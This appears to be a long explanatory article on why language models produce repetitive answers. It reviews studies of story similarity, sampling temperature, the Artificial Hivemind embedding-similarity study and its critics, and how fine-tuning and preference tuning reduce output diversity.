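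Annotators read a reference story and two candidates, all written from the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. They were told to compare themes, events and outcomes, and to ignore style, setting and names. Two annotators judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86 per cent of them. When one model wrote the reference and the candidates came from another model and a person, annotators chose the other model's story 91 per cent of the time.

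An automated method then judged 53,240 triplets. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and the method chose the candidate whose summary had the higher embedding similarity to the reference. It agreed with the human annotators 82 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

If a model's second story were no closer to its first than anyone else's story, the method would choose it about half the time. For most of the larger models, it chose the second story 80 to 90 per cent of the time, though for Kimi K2.5 the figure was 74 per cent. For human stories it was 31 per cent, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models write a kind of average story, which resembles many human stories but lacks their variety.

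This comparison sets two samples from one model against stories by two people, but one person writing twice might also repeat themselves. It is still relevant to a user who wants alternatives and could ask several people instead. However, the results show only which of two stories is closer to a third, so two stories from the same model could be closer to each other than to a human story and still differ enough to give a reader a real choice.

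Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried to make the stories more varied by having the models in a group take turns, showing each one every story written so far, and telling it to write something as different as possible. A model's two stories became less alike, but they generally remained closer to each other than to other models' stories. The models' stories also stayed much closer to one another than to human ones. Asking one model for a second answer, which is an easier test, worked much better on NoveltyBench's short prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel used a small trained model as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators only 77 per cent of the time.

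### Drawing more samples

More samples can't reduce the number of distinct answers in a set, but they add new ones slowly when the model has a strong favourite. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the expected number of distinct answers in $k$ independent samples is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a model gives five different answers with probabilities of 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 per cent. Five samples contain 1.9 distinct answers on average, ten contain 2.5 and twenty contain 3.3. A user who reads twenty responses instead of ten therefore gains less than one new answer on average. If the five answers were equally likely, ten samples would contain 4.5 of them on average.

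These probabilities are invented, but ten samples from them give a count of different answers similar to NoveltyBench's figures for the large models of 2025. Newer models' counts for one-word answers are lower still, and someone who asks Claude Opus 5.5 for a tree eight times will probably read "oak" eight times. A program could draw hundreds of samples and show the user only the distinct ones. The user would have less to read, but the program would still have to generate every sample, and it would need a reliable way to recognise duplicates.

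### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature should produce new answers sooner, but it also makes the model more likely to sample one of the many bad tokens. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that next-token probabilities typically have a sharp peak over a few good tokens, followed by a very long tail of good and bad tokens mixed together.

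To see the effect of the tail, suppose one token has a probability of 90 per cent, nine good alternatives share 9.9 per cent, and 10,000 bad tokens share the remaining 0.1 per cent.

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine good alternatives | 10,000 bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58.5% | 27.9% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 18.7% | 62.6% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the good alternatives are nearly three times as likely as before, but the bad tokens are 135 times as likely. A response contains many tokens, and one bad token can spoil it.

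To measure this exactly, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used tasks where they could list every valid answer, such as naming a random US state. They define validity as the probability that a response is valid, and diversity as

$$\text{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers and $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice among them. A model that names all 50 states equally often has a diversity of 1, and one that always names the same state has a diversity of 1/50. As the temperature rose, a substantial share of the probability went to invalid responses before the states became anywhere near equally likely.

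Longer responses also lose more diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the valid tokens rank first and each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. If a response has $m$ points where more than one token would be valid, and nearly every response must be valid, diversity can't be much above $2^{-m}$. With ten such points, that is about one in a thousand. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but in a test with random digits, longer sequences lost more diversity at the same level of validity.

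Cutting off the least likely tokens, as top-p does, only works if the good tokens rank above the bad ones, and often they don't. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a story with "In". The token ranked 208th turned this into the misspelling "Ineeded", while the token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a story about Darth Vader's castle that received full marks from the same model acting as judge. Any cutoff that keeps "Darth" also keeps the token that causes the misspelling.

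Banayeeanzade and colleagues then tested an ideal filter, which used tokens already judged valid for the first two steps of each response and left the rest to ordinary sampling. The average embedding distance between responses (one minus their embedding similarity) was 0.40, against 0.25 for temperature alone and 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that the models could produce good alternatives that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. The filter is impractical because it requires checking a huge number of possible continuations in advance.

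Modest increases in temperature help a little. *G2* (2025) tested several sampling methods on NoveltyBench's curated prompts, and raising the temperature to 1.3 added 0.61 distinct answers. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of the small open model OLMo 3 7B. In the version with supervised fine-tuning only, the rate at which their judge chose the model's own second story fell from 99 to 77 per cent as the temperature rose. Temperature made little difference in the two versions with further training, and changing top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three. They didn't test temperatures above 1 or try these settings on the leading models.

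Many models ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh repeated the census with a requested temperature of 0, which should make a model give its most likely answer every time, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

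## Measuring similarity: the Artificial Hivemind study and its re-examination

Counting distinct answers requires deciding whether each pair is the same or different. Researchers can instead calculate a similarity score for each pair. This works for texts of any length and needs no classifier trained on human labels, but it doesn't establish which scores indicate near-duplicates.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took this approach with more than 70 models. They concluded that each model repeats itself on open-ended requests and that different models converge on the same ideas. In September 2026, a group of critics re-analysed many of the same answers. They accept that the answers score as very similar but dispute how much of that similarity is repetition.

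### Fifty answers to each request

Jiang and colleagues took their requests from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that NoveltyBench also uses. They used GPT-4o to select 26,070 requests that seemed to allow several good answers from a pool of 37,426 short English requests. To check the selection, they showed 100 of the requests to 86 people, with three people judging each request. A majority considered 89 of them open-ended, and about 81 per cent of the time people thought a request had at least three reasonable answers.

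The main experiment used 100 requests, such as one for a metaphor involving time. The study sampled 50 independent answers to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues describe these settings as highly random, but NoveltyBench allowed more variation by sampling at the same temperature without the top-p cutoff.

An embedding model from OpenAI then turned each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings usually point in similar directions. The embedding similarity of two answers with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

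$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers to get one figure for each model on each request.

Artificial Hivemind gives the most detail on 25 models, the largest or strongest in their families. For these, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases and above 0.9 in 44 per cent. Across all the models tested, it was above 0.8 in about 70 per cent. Small models account for much of the difference, as they did on NoveltyBench. Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B passed 0.8 on only 20 of the 100 requests, while its much larger qwen-max did so on 92. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

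Requests with more possible answers didn't produce much more variety. The average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one person thought allowed more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the others. Rewording a request made little difference either. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording, and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase. A user who rewords a question should therefore expect answers only slightly less alike than those from the regenerate button.

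### When different models agree

A user can get around a repetitive model by asking another one, as long as the two repeat different things. Suppose one assistant always recommends the RAV4, a second the Honda Civic and a third the Mazda CX-5. A person who consults all three has three cars to consider. If all three recommend the RAV4, the second and third add no new option. The user could also mistake their agreement for three independent opinions, when the models may have learned the preference from much the same text.

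Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. DeepSeek-V3's answers had a similarity of 0.81 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.86 among DeepSeek-V3's own answers and 0.88 among GPT-4o's, so switching between these two models reduced the similarity only modestly. The abstract of *Artificial Hivemind* emphasizes the likeness between models more than repetition within one, but by these figures a model's answers are closer to each other than to another model's.

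Some of the overlap is word for word. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, which is less surprising since both come from the same developer.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. If each model repeated its own distinctive answer, all 50 could come from one model. On average, they came from about eight. The critics calculated that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 models, so eight is well below the count expected from complete mixing. The count is hard to interpret because neither side knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 varied writers had responded.

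### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues print several pairs of answers with their scores, including some responses to a request for a short summary of the Nissan R390, a racing car. In a pair that scores 0.956, both answers describe a car built for the Le Mans race with a 3.5-litre V8 engine, but they disagree about whether it had 550 or 600 horsepower. In a pair that scores 0.803, one answer describes a Le Mans car with a 3.5-litre V8, and the other describes a made-up touring car with a 3.0-litre V6, built by an Australian branch of Nissan. Someone who had read only the answer about the touring car would learn a lot from the other one, so the two aren't near-duplicates, even though their score is above 0.8.

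The original study compares its scores only with the similarity between answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. The critics repeated this measurement and found that about one such pair in 2,000 reaches 0.8. They argue that the comparison is too easy. It might pair a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same request would also score far higher than that, because they were writing about the same thing.

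The critics instead measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, came from 43 open models responding to 50 requests. The critics grouped the answers by idea automatically, using their embeddings. Separately, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and assign each answer to one core idea, without using embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

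| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, with min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |

A fifth to a third of the pairs with different ideas therefore pass the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of repetition. But the original pairs pass it two to three times as often, so a shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity.

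These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much repetition remains. Suppose that a share $d$ of the original pairs express different ideas, that 20 per cent of those pass 0.8, and that every pair with the same idea passes. Then

$$0.612 = 0.20\,d + (1 - d)$$

which gives $d = 0.49$. With the higher figure of 32 per cent, $d$ is 0.57. If some pairs with the same idea fall below 0.8, as they surely do, $d$ must be smaller still. So at least 40 to 50 per cent of the original pairs would repeat an idea. The two samples cover different models and requests, and two ideas from one model may resemble each other more than ideas from two models, so the true figure could fall outside this range.

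A score for an individual pair is much less informative. If one pair of answers to a request shares an idea and another pair does not, going by Claude Fable 5's labels, the pair with the same idea has the higher similarity about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The typical similarity between answers with different ideas also varied from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 requests. A chat product that hid every answer whose similarity to another was above 0.8 would remove real alternatives on some requests and let near-duplicates through on others.

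Both sides agree that a model's answers to the same request tend to have a similarity score of around 0.8 or higher. The critics had 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write metaphors about 12 topics, and the average similarity within a model was 0.805. They consider this consistent with the original result and found no sign that newer models had fixed the problem. The results match less closely than they may appear to, because only six of the 12 topics averaged above 0.8, compared with 79 per cent of the cases in the original study. The requests also differed, so the lower share doesn't show that models have improved.

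### How similar people's answers are

The critics' comparison also has a weakness: models wrote all the answers, so any habits of phrasing that models share could raise the similarity between different ideas. Human answers that express different ideas might score well below 0.70. The original study has no human answers to the same requests. Jiang and colleagues did collect thousands of human ratings, but these cover the quality of answers, not whether two answers are alike.

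Even a model's strong preference for one answer is hard to judge without human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so may be reproducing a common human choice. The critics paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), published a month later, does include a comparison with people, across 23 models and 13 languages. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers by different people to the same prompts. The gap was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language.

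Like the earlier comparison of stories, this one is between repeated answers from one model and single answers from several people. Comparing different models with different people is a better match, and most pairs of models were still more alike than the people were, so the topic alone is unlikely to explain the similarity. But people also differ in how much they write and how formally, and embeddings reflect those differences, so part of the gap may be in style rather than ideas. The human figure of 0.657 can't be compared directly with the critics' 0.70 to 0.72 because they come from different prompts.

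### One river or two clusters

The original study's best-known example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers from 25 models and reported two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

They made the plot with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The plot shows only the first two directions. When the critics applied the same method to the 43 models' answers to this request, those two directions captured only 18 per cent of the variation. Answers that looked close together on such a plot could be far apart in the directions it omits.

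The critics also ran several clustering programs, which mostly found more than two clusters. These counts are weak evidence because they depend heavily on the method. On samples of 750 of the original answers, one program found 16 to 18 clusters, while two others found between one and three.

Labels based on the text are more convincing. Claude Fable 5 labelled each answer by what it compared time to. In the critics' own set of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used a river, 18 per cent a sculptor, 16 per cent a thief and 14 per cent a weaver. Some answers contained several metaphors, so these figures overlap. In the 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90 per cent used a river, 4.5 per cent a thief and 3.3 per cent weaving. In 198 of 200 answers, a second copy of the labelling model, given only the text, agreed with the first about whether a river was present. No person repeated the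 check, but it's easy to see whether a metaphor mentions a river.

So there is one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones, with no sizable second cluster. Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section than in their description of the plot. They acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embeddings may not capture all the ways answers vary.

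Many of the less common metaphors come from answers that list several. The prompt asked for one metaphor, but 132 of the critics' 750 answers gave several, and all 132 came from five of the 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave several in 86 per cent of its answers. Of the 37 metaphors the critics identified, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river.

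Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Of the 12 topics the critics tested, it had the highest average similarity between answers from the same model, at 0.854, while food had the lowest, at 0.741. The most common idea accounted for 68 per cent of a sample of answers about time but only 23 per cent of those about nature. Someone who wants several metaphors for nature can therefore expect much more variety than the famous example suggests.

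### What the min-p test can establish

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a different sampling method, min-p, would make the answers more varied. Min-p discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set the fraction at 0.1, so the cutoff is 5 per cent when the most likely token has a probability of 50 per cent, and 1 per cent when it has a probability of 10 per cent. The method therefore allows more alternatives when no token is very likely. It also removes the least likely tokens, so the researchers could raise the temperature to 2.

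Fewer pairs of answers scored above 0.9 than before, but 81 per cent still scored above 0.7 and 61.2 per cent above 0.8. The drop from 79 to 61.2 per cent measures the improvement only roughly, because Jiang and colleagues describe the first figure as a share of averages and the second as a share of individual pairs. They concluded that sampling methods leave too much to the user and that developers need to preserve variety "at the model training level".

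This matters to users because they can change a prompt but can't retrain a model. If only training helps, someone who gets four near-duplicates has to wait for the developer to release a better model.

The critics make three objections. The failure of one sampling method doesn't show that others would fail. Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change in training, so they have no evidence that training would work better. And min-p may have been a poor choice for the test, because it's doubtful that min-p increases variety at all. Its inventors had asked people to rate texts produced with different sampling methods, and a later reanalysis of those ratings found no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

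The first two objections defeat the conclusion about training even if min-p works to some extent. The critics also found that rewording the prompt to ask for originality made answers more varied, as measured by embeddings, which is another reason not to dismiss methods that don't require retraining. Jiang and colleagues leave the matter more open elsewhere in the paper, where they say they haven't established what causes the similarity and plan to study other sampling methods as well as new training objectives. The min-p result is still useful as a narrower warning that this setting left most pairs of answers very similar, even at a high temperature.

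### Four answers on the screen

An average similarity can't tell a user whether a set of four answers contains an alternative. Four answers form six pairs. If all six pairs score 0.80, the set might consist of four loose rewordings of one idea. But suppose that three answers use a river and score 0.90 with one another, while the fourth uses a thief and scores 0.70 with each of them. The average is then

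$$\frac{3 \times 0.90 + 3 \times 0.70}{6} = 0.80$$

Only the user who gets the second set has a real alternative. The scores in this example are invented, but 0.70 is about what the critics found for different ideas.

Someone who reads only four answers would see about the same variety whether the metaphors about time form two clusters or one cluster with a long tail. Four answers drawn at random from the critics' 617 single metaphors would all be rivers 52 per cent of the time, and they would contain 1.6 different images on average. If 85 per cent of the metaphors were still rivers and all the rest were weavers, the average would be 1.5. These draws mix 15 models, and four answers from one model would contain no more variety on average.

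The difference matters when a program draws many samples and shows the user only the distinct ones. Fifty draws from the critics' answers would contain nearly five different images on average, while fifty draws from two clusters could contain at most two. If the tail is real, a program could find the thief and the sculptor by drawing enough samples.

The evidence of repetition is weaker when four answers come from four different models. The lowest average similarity between models, 0.71, is about what the critics measured for answers with different ideas, so a score like that doesn't show that two models gave the same answer. The highest average, 0.82, is harder to explain without shared ideas. When one answer is a strong common favourite, as the river is for metaphors about time, all four models will often give it.

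## Whether preference tuning causes the narrowing

Jiang and colleagues asked developers to preserve variety during training, but they hadn't tested which part of training reduces it. Researchers usually suspect preference tuning, but the early evidence was mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that summaries became more alike after RLHF, while the model that popularized the term "mode collapse" had probably never gone through RLHF. Since then, researchers have derived how preference tuning should change a model's probabilities in theory, and have compared models before and after each stage of training.

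### How a taste for typical text narrows the answers

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the NoveltyBench team) call this tendency typicality bias and argue that raters share it. A rater who sees two equally good jokes may choose the more conventional one, and the reward model then learns to give conventional jokes higher scores.

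To express this as an equation, they need a measure of how typical a text is. They use the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model learns from a vast amount of ordinary text. For a given prompt, the reward for a response $y$ is then

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + c$$

where $q(y)$ is how good the response really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The constant $c$ raises or lowers the reward of every response to the same prompt equally.

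RLHF maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$ for every response:

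$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best possible policy, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Tuning therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When the expression for the biased reward replaces $r(y)$, the constant $c$ drops out because it is the same for every response. The bias term becomes $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. It combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there:

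$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescaled. Any positive bias makes this power greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already more likely.

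Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, with base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6.

| Answer | Base probability | Raised to the power 6 | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.004096 | 84% |
| B | 30% | 0.000729 | 15% |
| C | 20% | 0.000064 | 1.3% |
| D | 10% | 0.000001 | 0.02% |

The chance that four independent samples are all identical rises from 3.5 to 49 per cent after tuning, and the average number of different answers among them falls from 2.6 to 1.5. A user who likes D best has a 34 per cent chance of seeing it in four samples from the base model. Fewer than one in a thousand sets of four from the tuned model contain it, although D is as good as the other answers.

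The two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ combine into one only if preference tuning starts from the base model. In practice, it usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. The bias then shifts that model towards the answers that are most probable under the base model, and how much this narrows the answers depends on whether the same answers are most probable under both models.

### How strong the bias is

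The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the example are invented. To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the response to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with likelihoods from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in likelihood went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

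On four other preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood 54 to 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of these datasets, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias. But these datasets mostly lack separate ratings for correctness, so this comparison doesn't separate a preference for typical text from a preference for better answers.

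Even the HelpSteer pairs are matched only on correctness. One of two equally correct responses may be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign it a higher probability. Raters who prefer that response are then rewarding quality, but their preference still raises the estimate of $\alpha$, which is meant to measure bias.

The size of the estimate is a bigger problem. The derivation uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens in a response, but the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For a response of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the sum, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the sum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power is only 1.057, and answer A in the example would rise from 40 to 41 per cent instead of 84. A power of 6 or 7 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.001. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but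 doesn't show whether it is large enough to explain the repetition users see. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work, so they have no evidence that removing the bias would keep a model's answers varied.

### Narrowing without a biased rater

Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no taste for typical text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula for the best policy and divide one response's probability by another's:

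$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 7.4 times as likely at the value of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used. At 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor has 44 digits. A reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so a small scoring error can decide which of two equally good answers users see.

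A small majority can decide it too. In Cai and Zheng's example, 51 per cent of users prefer answer A and 49 per cent prefer B. Reward models usually assume that the share of raters who prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)})$, so a reward model that fits these users perfectly scores A higher by 0.04. If the two answers are equally likely before tuning, the formula gives the following results:

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Probability of A after tuning | Chance that four samples include B |
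|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 7% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

The 49 per cent who prefer B will usually find it among four samples if the penalty is strong, but almost never if it is weak, even with unbiased raters and an accurate reward model.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. Four equally good answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep those proportions, whatever the value of $\beta$. Exact ties are common when a program checks answers and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Tuning then removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions to each other.

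These results describe the policy that perfect training would reach, and real training may behave differently. The formula implies that a heavier KL penalty preserves more diversity, but in Kirk and colleagues' test, a heavier penalty reduced diversity.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens on the way. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and continuously adjusts its probabilities to increase its average reward. The advantage $a_i$ of an outcome is its reward minus the current average. They prove that the balance between two outcomes changes at the rate

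$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The equation multiplies each advantage by the outcome's current probability because the learner receives more feedback on outcomes it chooses more often. Suppose two good answers with a reward of 1 have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and bad answers with a reward of 0 make up the rest. The average reward is 0.6, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is $0.16 - 0.08 = 0.08$, so the more likely answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

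Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but in their equation the drift slows as the bad answers disappear, because the advantages of the good ones shrink towards zero. If all the answers have the same reward, there is no drift. They also describe the result as independent of KL regularisation, provided the objective remains average reward, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, training that runs to completion ends at the policy GX-Chen and colleagues describe, where equally rewarded answers have their original proportions. The feedback loop therefore better describes training that has no penalty or stops early. In one experiment on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used on language models, put most of its probability on one region.

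Biased raters are therefore only one possible cause. Typicality bias and the feedback loop both favour the answer that was most likely at the start, while a small difference in reward can promote whichever answer scores highest. These mechanisms can also work together, and only measurements on real models can show how much variety they remove.

### The same model before and after tuning

The most dramatic comparison is in *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), which had the base and aligned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B each answer 200 factual questions ten times. A program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. On average, the ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the aligned model. All ten fell into one group for 1 per cent of questions with the base model and 28.5 per cent with the aligned model.

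Much of this agreement is no loss to the user. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and in one of Liu's experiments with another aligned model, all ten answers explained that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. A user who has read one of these answers would not benefit from nine different ones.

The gap also depends on answer length. The main comparison used answers of at most 40 tokens, about 27 words on average. When Liu allowed 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the aligned model's count rose from 3.02 to 8.30. A measure based on letter pairs counts a reworded copy as a new answer, and longer answers give a model more room to reword. Of the full set of 790 questions, 322 had answers that formed several groups by letter pairs but only one by embedding similarity.

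Comparing a base model with a finished one doesn't show which stage caused the difference, because both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning happen in between. Qwen3-14B has no public intermediate version, so Liu used two model families that do. In the Zephyr family, built on Mistral 7B, the average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO. Liu blames DPO because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5 to 4 per cent at that stage. But that is a rise from three questions to eight, and the two stages reduced the average count by almost the same amount. In the Tulu 3 family, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell slightly after supervised fine-tuning and partly recovered after DPO and further reinforcement learning.

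Tulu 3 shows a different pattern in creative writing. Zhang and colleagues asked the 70B version to continue poems and measured diversity by the average embedding distance between the results. Diversity fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. DPO nearly halved the remaining diversity, as their theory would predict. But supervised fine-tuning had removed more than twice as many points before the model saw any preference data, so typicality bias in the preference data can't explain most of the loss.

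### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on training stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B, all trained from one base model by three different routes. The model's developers published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, stories and questions about contested values.

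The "Think" versions learned to reason before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, and was followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable rewards. The "Instruct" versions went through the same three kinds of training but learned to answer directly, from examples from a wider range of sources. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

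On average, Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4 points in DPO. Instruct had lost 38 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and lost another 23 points in DPO. They ended up in nearly the same place, with 38 and 34 per cent of the original diversity. Set beside the other stage comparisons, the pattern looks like this:

| Model and task | Diversity left after supervised fine-tuning | Diversity left after preference tuning | Source |
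|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B, factual questions | 93% | 86% | Liu |
| Tulu 3 8B, factual questions | 95% | 98% | Liu |

Each figure is a share of the base model's score. The last row's second figure includes a further stage of reinforcement learning. The rows use different measures, and the letter-pair measure in the last two is the least sensitive to repeated ideas, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In all five rows, supervised fine-tuning removed at least as much of the original diversity as preference tuning did.

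Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the method, since the same sequence of methods had different effects in Think and Instruct. The comparison is confounded, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, whose outputs had already narrowed. Fine-tuning that model on more varied data raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level, so supervised fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it.

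RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, so reinforcement learning by itself removed little. The final reinforcement learning stage of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty, a condition under which the feedback loop described by Sinha and colleagues should be strongest. That stage raised Think's diversity by 4 points and lowered Instruct's by 5. But on grade-school mathematics, where a program rewards correct answers, it removed another 37 per cent of the base model's diversity from Instruct. Reinforcement learning can evidently cause diversity to collapse, but it doesn't do so on every task.

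The narrowing is more in meaning than in wording. When Think wrote stories, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user comparing these stories would see different phrasing and might mistake it for a real choice. On questions about contested values, where a user might want several points of view, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity.

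Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, and diversity didn't recover, apart from small increases on two tasks. Their conclusion that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone is broader than this test supports, because it covered only one such change and no prompts that ask for alternatives.

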